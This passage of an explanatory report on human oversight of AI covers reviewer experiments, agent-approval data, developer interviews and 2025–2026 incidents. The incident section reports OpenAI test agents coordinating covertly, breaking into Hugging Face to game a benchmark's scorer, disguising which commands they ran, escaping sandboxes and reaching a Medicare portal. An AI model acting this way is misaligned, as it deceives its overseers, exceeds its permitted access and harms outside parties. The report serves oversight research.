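The researchers then tried other displays. Participants caught the fewest errors when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps. People who accepted a wrong answer often did so because the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A summary of the task's requirements worked best and was also the most popular, so the team used it in a new design that also listed the agent's assumptions.

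In the final study, another 12 participants found errors faster with the new design, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. A company that judged the design by speed and user confidence, rather than accuracy, would have considered it a success.

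### The pooled evidence

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The difference was −0.23 in Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two group averages by the typical spread of individual scores. Working together tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI and to reduce it when the AI was better.

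Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but they again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35).

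If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. A g of −0.35 means the average combination of person and AI does better than only about 36% of results from the stronger of the two alone. Both effects can occur in the same task, as with the earlier radiologist, who found more bleeds with the tool than without it, but fewer than the tool found alone.

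In Gaube and colleagues' terms, the average experiment shows no synergy. But many of these experiments measured speed or creative quality, and helping to write a story is not oversight, so the average doesn't show that overseers are useless. Results also varied greatly between experiments, which makes the average a poor guide to any particular workplace.

The comparison with AI alone also rests on 171 of the 1,955 results. For the other 91%, researchers did not measure how the AI performed by itself, so those results cannot show whether the person made its work better or worse.

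For the update, AI agents searched for papers, selected them and extracted the numbers. The human authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. Errors could have affected the averages, and the authors call for larger independent checks. Reassuringly, the pattern matches the 2024 analysis, which used conventional methods.

### What has helped

Making errors visible was the clearest success in these experiments. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were good at spotting bad code once a check had failed. Employers may therefore catch more errors by adding automatic tests that expose hidden faults than by telling reviewers to concentrate. For instance, a payment system could compare each refund with the original order and show the clerk only the mismatches. Such tests catch only errors that someone has thought of in advance.

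Fixing the system can also help more than relying on the reviewer. In the Commission's experiment, the fair model removed gender bias from people's choices but not nationality bias. It was also less accurate than the generic model (about 85% compared with 91–92%), so an employer under pressure to perform might choose the discriminatory one.

The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people gained more from AI when it explained its output, but they may not have caught more errors. If a system is right 90% of the time and an explanation persuades a less accurate reviewer to accept everything, her accuracy rises to 90% even though she catches no errors. The professionals in the Commission's experiment saw how each characteristic had affected the AI's grade, but they neither followed its good advice nor avoided its bias. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier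 research in which the benefit of explanations depended on their type and on the difficulty of the task.

Dividing the work may be more promising. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, even compared with the better of the two alone. The finding was exploratory, and experiments with divided work may differ in other ways. But it fits the example of the doctor who has examined the patient, since a person adds most when she does or knows something the system doesn't.

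The evidence on training is weaker than news coverage suggests. Some of Wilson and colleagues' participants took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious links between race and status, before they screened résumés. HRD reported that bias dropped by 13%. The paper presents this figure as a trend, and none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. The test also teaches people about their own prejudices rather than how a particular AI system fails.

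Some designers try to slow people down, for example by making reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's, so that wrong advice can't shape their first answer. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which incorrect support from a supposed AI system affected how participants judged defendants.

A compulsory pause is simpler, but it adds a lot of waiting if it applies to everything. Pausing for thirty seconds before each of 1,000 approvals adds more than eight hours, while doing so only before the 20 least reversible actions adds ten minutes. A pause also gives a reviewer more time but no new information, so Sele and Chugunova's participants would have gained little from another minute with the same nine facts.

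AI-written critiques could supply some of that information by pointing out possible faults. In Kirgis and colleagues' trial of AI-run research, an AI reviewer found many of the faults that human experts later identified, but it buried the fatal ones among minor complaints. A critique would help a busy overseer more if it started with the most serious problem and included a way to check it. The critic also needs testing for false alarms, which would waste the overseer's attention.

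### From the laboratory to the workplace

These experiments cannot show how reliably trained staff catch errors when the stakes are real. A radiologist has years of practice, a professional reputation and a patient who may die if she misses a bleed, so she may be more careful than someone paid a few dollars for 25 minutes online. The Commission's experiment used professionals and still got poor results, which suggests that experience in a field is not enough, but they were judging strangers' ability to add up numbers, which is far from their normal work.

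Errors can also be harder to catch in real work than in experiments. A quarter of the estimates in Sele and Chugunova's experiment counted as large errors, but a good medical or coding tool may fail once in several hundred cases, and people struggle to stay alert for errors that rare. An hour-long experiment also can't show what happens to an overseer's attention or skills over two years.

Laboratory subjects usually work alone, while employees can ask colleagues, read complaints and notice when the same error recurs. Most of the experiments therefore test Gaube and colleagues' real-time layer and provide little evidence about the other layers. Their results are a strong reason not to depend on one person at a screen, but a much weaker reason to doubt oversight by an organisation.

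Studying real decisions is difficult too. Aylin Caliskan, the Washington experiment's senior author, told HRD that real hiring data are almost impossible to get because they are so sensitive. Even with the data, researchers might not know which decisions were wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that to protect job applicants' fundamental rights, an overseer would have to apply EU non-discrimination law, which depends heavily on context, and not just the software provider's statistical measure of fairness. If lawyers disagree about the right outcome, it is hard to prove that a recruiter deferred too much to the software.

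Where the right answer is clear, a company could test its own reviewers by occasionally inserting harmless fake errors into their normal work, much as Anthropic's vendor did with the dangerous command, and counting how many they catch. If reviewers caught 14 of 100, the true rate would probably lie between about 8% and 22%, which is precise enough to show that the review isn't working. The company would have to tell staff that it runs such tests, which might make them more alert. It would also need to count how often reviewers reject correct output, since those who fear missing a fake error may start to reject too much.

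## How people oversee AI agents in daily use

Records of ordinary work show how people supervise AI agents outside experiments in which researchers plant mistakes for them to find. The most detailed records come from software development, where people adopted agents early. Experienced programmers let agents do more without asking for approval and check the work in other ways, some of which are much more effective than others.

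### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses 998,481 tool calls made by agents that the company's customers built on its models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Anthropic could also follow whole sessions of its own programming agent, Claude Code. Claude classified the data because privacy rules prevented staff from reading the transcripts.

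At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless users changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.)

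Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. People who approve every step have little reason to interrupt, but once they let the agent run, they have to step in when it goes wrong. That is plausible, but experience may explain less of the change than it seems to. The figures on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. Anthropic also reports the rates of automatic approval and interruption separately, so they don't show how often people interrupt in sessions with automatic approval.

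Most interruptions were about getting the work done. In 32% of cases, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. Some of these interruptions may have prevented damage, but nobody counted how many.

Most turns are short enough to watch, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people would read a log closely for that long. Claude stopped by itself to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These pauses are useful, but they depend on the agent detecting its own uncertainty, so they don't catch mistakes it makes confidently.

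### How many actions have a person behind them

In the sample of customers' agents, 80% of tool calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 73% is a maximum because Claude sometimes found a person where there was none. Anthropic checked its classifications by hand and found that it was nearly always right when it said no person was involved. At least 27% of the calls, or about 270,000, therefore had nobody visibly involved, though customers may review some of that work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 actions in this sample, although some were probably simulations, which Anthropic cannot reliably distinguish from real use.

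People were less involved in complex tasks, where mistakes are probably hardest to spot. They were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Possible reasons are that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that experienced users may take on more of the complex work.

### Three prompts in a hundred, two plans in five

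In August 2026 Anthropic published further figures on Claude Code. Users rejected 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. About half of active command-line users had also written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were extremely broad. A rule that allows any Python program, for instance, in practice lets Claude do almost anything on the computer.

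Users may reject plans more often than single prompts partly because a plan bundles many decisions. If a user objected to 3% of individual steps and rejected any plan containing one such step, a plan with 16 independent steps would have a 39% chance of rejection. Users may also read plans more carefully than prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. The gap in rejection rates doesn't prove this, but it does suggest that reviewing one plan can raise as many objections as 16 prompts, with a single interruption.

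A high approval rate does not prove that a reviewer is careless, since most actions are safe. OpenAI found that its automatic reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions referred to it in a sample of internal work.

Claude Code now reviews actions automatically by default, but it goes back to asking the user for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress. On 22 October Anthropic announced that automatic review would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, which will bring it to many people who don't write code.

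### A lower rate of harm, and what might explain it

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm rated 7 or higher, such as deleting rows from a live company database, occurred without the user's explicit request in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with automatic review.

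This is a correlation, because nobody randomly assigned sessions to either mode. Users may keep manual approval for their most dangerous work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories on Anthropic's website, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who does this. He leaves automatic review on for most tasks but checks each action himself when working on production infrastructure, the systems that customers rely on. If many users do the same, manual sessions will have more serious accidents even if manual review works just as well as automatic review.

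The users may differ too. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), automatic review started as a research preview in March and became generally available on 10 July, after the period studied. Its users in May and June were therefore early adopters, who may be more skilled or work for companies with better safeguards. Gusto, for example, also tightly limits its agents' permissions and inspects their instructions.

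Looking only at flagged sessions can also hide which mode is involved in more harm. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flag 1,000 manual ones and 3,000 automatic ones. At Anthropic's rates, 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged automatic ones would contain serious harm. Automatic review would be involved in more harm despite its lower rate among flagged sessions. Anthropic doesn't report what share of sessions it flagged in each mode, so outsiders can't rule this out.

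The experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that automatic review may well be safer. But Anthropic could have learned much more about real work if, when it changed the default, it had given automatic review to a random half of users and compared harm between the two halves across all their sessions.

### What developers say they do

Usage data record clicks but little of the work around them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who used agents at work at least weekly. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and most lasted about an hour. The developers oversaw agents in four ways: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it in real time and reviewing the result.

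One developer set limits by keeping a list of things the agent must never delete. Another maintained a file of instructions that explained the codebase to the agent, and called it "the most important asset". Others kept the default settings. One developer had to check the agent's work but could not choose its settings, because another team had configured it.

Planning took more effort. Developers drafted a plan with the agent, split the task into small pieces they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines themselves. They did this partly to save time on review later. They found it hard to judge how much detail to give the agent. One developer gave the example of a journey from X to Y with a break at T. An agent may write a program that always stops at T, when the developer wanted a setting for how long to stop.

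Few developers watched agents in real time, and most never read the agent's reasoning while it worked. They noticed warning signs, such as an unusually long run. This fits Anthropic's data, in which slowness was a common reason for interrupting, and suggests that people can interrupt fairly often without watching closely. Correcting an agent midway was unreliable. One developer found they had to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

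Developers talked most about reviewing finished work, and they reviewed it more thoroughly when the stakes were higher. One developer read and approved every line of code that colleagues would depend on, while another let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration that nobody would keep. Review was slow because they hadn't written the code, and they had to review everything again after each correction in case the agent had changed something else.

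They therefore took shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations or its summary of changes.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, but some are more defensible than others. Tests are a reasonable substitute for reading code if a person has checked that they cover what matters, although the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment often missed defects that the tests didn't expose. Reading the plan helps only if the agent follows it. The riskiest shortcut is trusting an agent on an unfamiliar subject, because the developer has no independent way to notice a mistake. One developer who hadn't known the programming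 language Go a month earlier delivered a feature in it after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

The sample is narrow. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most of the developers had years of programming experience and generous computing budgets. The researchers asked what people did before, during and after the agent's work, so the four forms partly reflect the questions. The developers were also describing their own behavior in interviews, and they may have been less careful in practice than they said.

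These developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which made watching the agents seem unnecessary, but watching may be impossible on longer tasks. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, who started an agent at 10 p.m. The agent worked until 5 a.m., and the engineer found three proposed code changes in the morning. When nobody is awake to step in, oversight depends on the limits set before the run and the review after it.

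### When output doubles

That review takes time, and agents can produce work much faster than companies can find reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague traditionally reviews before someone merges it into the product.

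The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume grew 3.1-fold because there were also more contributors. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Percentages hide how much the volume changed. The table applies He and colleagues' figures to every 100 pull requests at the start.

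| Human review | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on more changes than before, and they left about 9% more comments on each AI-written change than on a comparable change written by a person. But the number of changes that no person reviewed grew ninefold.

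The company did not undo a larger share of its changes afterwards. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is much weaker evidence that the missing reviews were unnecessary, because someone has to notice a fault before undoing the change, and people who read less code may notice fewer faults. The measure also misses security flaws and code that will be hard to maintain. The company had many new code repositories and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other companies might see smaller gains in output and less pressure on reviewers.

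*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found similar pressure in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, human comments per thousand lines of code fell by 64% for changes with traces of AI use and by 54% for other changes. Reviewers may not have done less, because the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code, and the same number of comments spread over that much code would produce a fall of about 65%. About 80% of changes without traces of AI use still got a human review, but the share was below 30% for accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes.

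Even a completed review doesn't show that anyone understands the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. They propose that independent auditors select pieces of AI research at a developer and ask the people responsible to explain them, at short notice and without AI help. If those people couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work. If a tenth of the work would fail, checking 22 pieces would give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. But they haven't yet tried these audits at a frontier developer, and a company that agreed to them would accept delays that its rivals could avoid.

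### Little evidence from other workplaces

Much less is known about how nurses, civil servants or customer service staff oversee agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that there is little empirical research on how people oversee AI in any real setting. Software accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's February sample, and no other field made up more than a few per cent. The sample includes agents that retrieve patients' medical records. Claude rated these agents as fairly risky but closely directed by people, but the ratings don't show whether anyone checked that the agent had retrieved the right record.

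Use of AI agents is spreading faster than evidence about how people oversee them. OpenAI reports that the number of individual users of its agent Codex who aren't developers grew 137-fold after August 2025, but this doesn't show how they supervise it. In a rare example from outside engineering, Vorwerck describes how Garner Health, a health technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 employees and connected it to its sales and customer support systems. The company's platform engineering manager says employees are relieved not to have to monitor agents for hours. He may be right, but he gives no error rate, and Anthropic has an interest in publishing accounts from satisfied customers.

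Findings about programmers may not apply elsewhere, because programmers can run code to see whether it works and can usually restore an earlier version. Anthropic points out that in law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's output may take considerable effort. A retailer whose agent issues refunds can't run a test to check whether a particular refund was fair. It might see from its monthly accounts that the agent pays out too much, but not which honest customers the agent refused.

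### Better oversight or less of it

Programmers, at least, are moving from approving each action to setting limits, agreeing plans and checking results. In Baum and Laux's terms, they are replacing gates with switches and with limits set in advance. This could be an improvement, because people object to plans far more often than to single commands, and a ban on deleting certain files doesn't depend on anyone being alert. Anthropic argues that rules requiring approval of every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It sells the agents that such rules would slow down, but the testers' poor results with dangerous commands support its argument.

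The same trend could also mean that people have stopped checking. Limits on an agent's actions cover only the problems someone foresaw, and checking results afterward is too late to stop an email that has already been sent. If an AI system does most of the reviewing, the person may know only that the agent's work passed an automated review.

Much depends on how people use the attention they save. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month both before and after output doubled, so little of the saved time seems to have gone into closer review. Some may have gone into planning, which the company's code records don't show.

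The case for approval prompts is strongest for the few actions that nobody can undo. If Anthropic's 0.8% held generally, eight of every 1,000 actions an agent took would be irreversible. At 20 seconds each, reviewing only those eight would take less than three minutes, while reviewing all 1,000 would take hours. Some users already work roughly this way. The manager at Garner Health, for instance, doesn't let automatic review approve messages to other people. OpenAI lets Codex carry out low-risk actions within fixed boundaries and stops riskier ones for review, though an automatic reviewer handles some of those. For this to work, the software has to recognise the eight actions before they happen, and the person has to read their prompts more carefully than most people seem to read prompts now.

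## What the incidents of 2025 and 2026 show about oversight

An approval prompt can stop an irreversible action only if someone has set up the prompt. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and nobody was approving their actions. A week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible.

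These are the best documented incidents of 2025 and 2026 that bear on human oversight. For each one, it helps to ask who was meant to be watching, who noticed the problem, how long that took, who could have stopped it and what changed afterwards.

### Warnings at OpenAI

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. It meant to isolate the agents from the open internet and from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

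OpenAI's security staff were supposed to be watching, with help from automated alerts. The company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes several signs of trouble.

| Date in 2026 | What came to light | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no halt |
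| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded a shared software service, and responders found that someone had taken control of it | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
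| 19–20 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Investigated, found the link to Hugging Face and stopped the test |

The monitoring worked on 27 June, two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. The responders found the message board the agents were using to communicate, but the test was allowed to continue. Better detection would have helped that day only if it had changed that decision.

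OpenAI does not explain that decision. The alert may have been easy to dismiss because staff expect agents in a hacking test to behave like hackers. A radiologist who explains away a suspicious score makes a similar mistake.

When the shared service broke down a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, a sign noticed at the real-time layer never reached the systemic layer. OpenAI fixed the specific weakness it had found and restarted its cyber tests, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

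Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed these signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. But OpenAI doesn't report how many similar alerts the same staff investigated and rightly dismissed, so outsiders can't tell whether the decision of 27 June was careless or a rare mistake among many sensible judgements.

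### The weekend of the attack

On 8 July, agents set up a new message board inside the rebuilt service. Within three hours, 53 of them had posted 1,188 messages. METR found that by 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve. OpenAI later found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents looked for a way to fool the program that scored them, and most of those METR sampled aimed to find information about it at Hugging Face. They spent much of their effort trying to get past a cheating check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on. Removing the impossible tasks beforehand would have taken away much of the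 motive for the attack, even without monitoring the agents.

Early on Saturday 11 July, an agent obtained confidential data from one of Hugging Face's servers. That afternoon another agent began running its own commands there. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one server process to having administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

Hugging Face's own defences caught the agents. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits software that uses a language model to separate real threats from routine security signals. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about two days after the first intrusion. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its response that weekend was slower than it wanted.

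Without AI, people could not have reconstructed the attack in a reasonable time. The log contained more than 17,000 events, and one person reading an event a minute would have needed over 280 hours. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, whose safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used an open-weight model on its own computers and finished in hours.

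Hugging Face still didn't know who had attacked it when it told the police and published its account on 16 July. OpenAI discovered that its agents were involved four days later, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. It informed Hugging Face the same day and the public the day after. Hugging Face had therefore detected, stopped and disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew of its own involvement.

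The damage to customers seems to have been small. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets apparently connected with tests of this kind. Schneier nevertheless asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the case to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped from a laboratory. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The threat of prosecution might have made OpenAI's staff quicker to stop the test on 27 June, but it might also have made the company slower to admit what had happened.

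### Checks without people

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, but such refusals were rare. METR found that ethical doubts seldom changed what agents did, so an overseer could not have relied on the agents to stop themselves.

The agents did set up checks on one another. An agent could ask the others to hold off on an action, or veto it. One agent that wanted to email a researcher for access to a dataset first asked the others for consent. These checks had some of the same faults as human ones. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when none did. A person with a veto would not have had time to understand the request either.

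The attack lost momentum when a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, more than a day before Hugging Face locked out the rest. METR thinks some outside process probably ended their runs, but doesn't know which one. Nothing in either investigation indicates that a person ended them to stop the attack, so luck may have limited the damage as much as oversight did.

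### What the investigators could check

METR's account is more independent than OpenAI's, but it covers less of what went wrong with oversight. OpenAI set the dates for the inquiry, and the two organisations agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. So only OpenAI has described what staff did on 27 June, and METR did not examine why they let the test continue.

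OpenAI could also redact information that was not public. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. METR also admits that it knew a critical report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

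METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, even though agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. Sol tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had plainly behaved deceptively. METR saw no sign that Sol was lying but could not rule it out.

In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command from the one it actually ran. METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two are describing different attempts or different logs. An overseer who relies on an agent's records needs to know which account is right.

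According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators should also ask whether particular training caused the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the planned fixes address the cause. METR expects this fuller inquiry to take weeks or months, compared with the six days it spent at OpenAI.

### A new rule for uncertain alerts

OpenAI still needed time to stop everything once it understood what had happened. It ended the active ExploitGym tests on 20 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the research model's family, but on 29 July they found another copy still in use. The "Control Room" that OpenAI has since built would help only if it also covered copies people had forgotten.

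OpenAI has expanded the automated monitoring of its models' reasoning and actions, and the most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. Those staff can end an experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

This rule addresses the failure of 27 June, when the on-call staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have needed a reason to let it continue. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page. In Baum and Laux's terms, that would turn a switch into a gate, because after a serious alert the test could continue only if a person allowed it.

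The timing looks adequate. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so a pause should follow within about an hour, and the agents took most of a day to spread through Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it is judging the monitor on an attack it already knows about. The rule also depends on staff applying it honestly, and a team under pressure to finish an experiment might decide too quickly that an alert is "conclusively" false.

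### Pauses in training

OpenAI and Anthropic themselves decided to halt or pause some of their work. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack and of models derived from it. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

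OpenAI's next pause followed another escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public learned on 23 October that it had resumed.

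OpenAI used the pause to let teams of agents attack its defences. The agents escaped from their restricted environments, reached the internet and found ways to communicate with one another. OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses they had used. It reports finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but a more difficult route may still exist.

OpenAI could resume training without anyone outside the company agreeing that its repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, had found several other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness that affected its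 production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI will stop training after a serious warning, but much weaker evidence that it restarted at the right time.

### Twelve weeks before Australia knew

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' involvement on the day it found the connection, but it took far longer to notify the Australian government of a similar incident. An OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the government on 10 September.

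OpenAI therefore did not discover the access for at least six weeks. The government then waited another 10 to 40 days for notice, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. In total, 84 days passed between the access and the notice.

The first delay is a failure of monitoring, and the second concerns disclosure. A company may need a few days to establish what an agent did, and a hasty notice could be wrong. But until a portal's operator knows of a problem, it can't change passwords, examine its logs or warn patients. If it deletes its logs after 60 days, a notice on day 84 arrives too late to check the company's version of events against them. An early notice marked as provisional would avoid this, and incident-reporting laws could require one.

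Other incidents also came to light late, as the Medicare case did. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July, and The Straits Times reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### Malicious code that a person rejected

In July 2026, a human check stopped an agent during test runs at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. Malicious code reached an open-source software project, and its maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, rejected it.

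The maintainer had several advantages over someone watching an agent's actions in real time. The code could not enter the project without approval, so doing nothing was safe. Maintainers also know their own projects and are used to refusing contributions from strangers. This maintainer had no stake in whether the agent completed its task, unlike a user who wants the work done.

A similar gate gave Hugging Face less protection. During the July attack, an agent proposed a change to the company's private code, with a harmless-looking description that concealed its purpose. The change never became part of Hugging Face's product. However, the company's automatic checks had already run some of the agent's code before any decision on the proposal, and rejecting a proposal can prevent only what would happen after approval.

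One rejection doesn't show how reliable maintainers are. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands is a reason for caution, though its testers had no project of their own to protect. A maintainer who accepts well-disguised malicious code may not find out for months, and nobody can record the case until then.

### Signed without checking

Oversight also fails in more ordinary work. Lawyers in many countries have filed court documents that cite cases a language model invented. The lawyer who signs a filing is meant to check it, but often the opposing lawyer or the judge discovers the error when they can't find a cited case.

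These failures occurred even though the check is easy. A lawyer can look up whether a case exists, and checking 30 citations at two minutes each would take an hour. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, she has the power to correct the document and can easily get the necessary knowledge. She is also professionally responsible for it and may face a fine or disciplinary action. If she still files it unchecked, the most likely explanations are haste and misplaced trust, and a better stop button would not fix either.

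In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte made the same kind of mistake in a report for the Australian government. The report, which cost about A$440,000, reviewed a computer system used to penalise people on welfare benefits. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model and repaid part of its fee.

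Both Deloitte and the department that commissioned the report had a chance to catch the errors before publication. Each may have relied on the other, a risk whenever two reviewers share responsibility. Rudge, who had no formal role, knew the field well enough to recognise that a colleague had never written the book attributed to her. He raised the problem after publication, in time for a correction.

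The easiest remedy is to check every reference against a library catalogue or legal database before anyone signs the document. Software can do most of this and show the reviewer only the references it cannot find. A person must still read the real sources, because a real case may not support the argument, but she could do so without first losing time searching for cases that were never decided.

### Incidents without a denominator

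Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It had passed 500 cases by November 2025. Many involved people representing themselves, so the total is not a count of negligent lawyers. The total also leaves out inventions that nobody noticed or that a lawyer deleted before filing.

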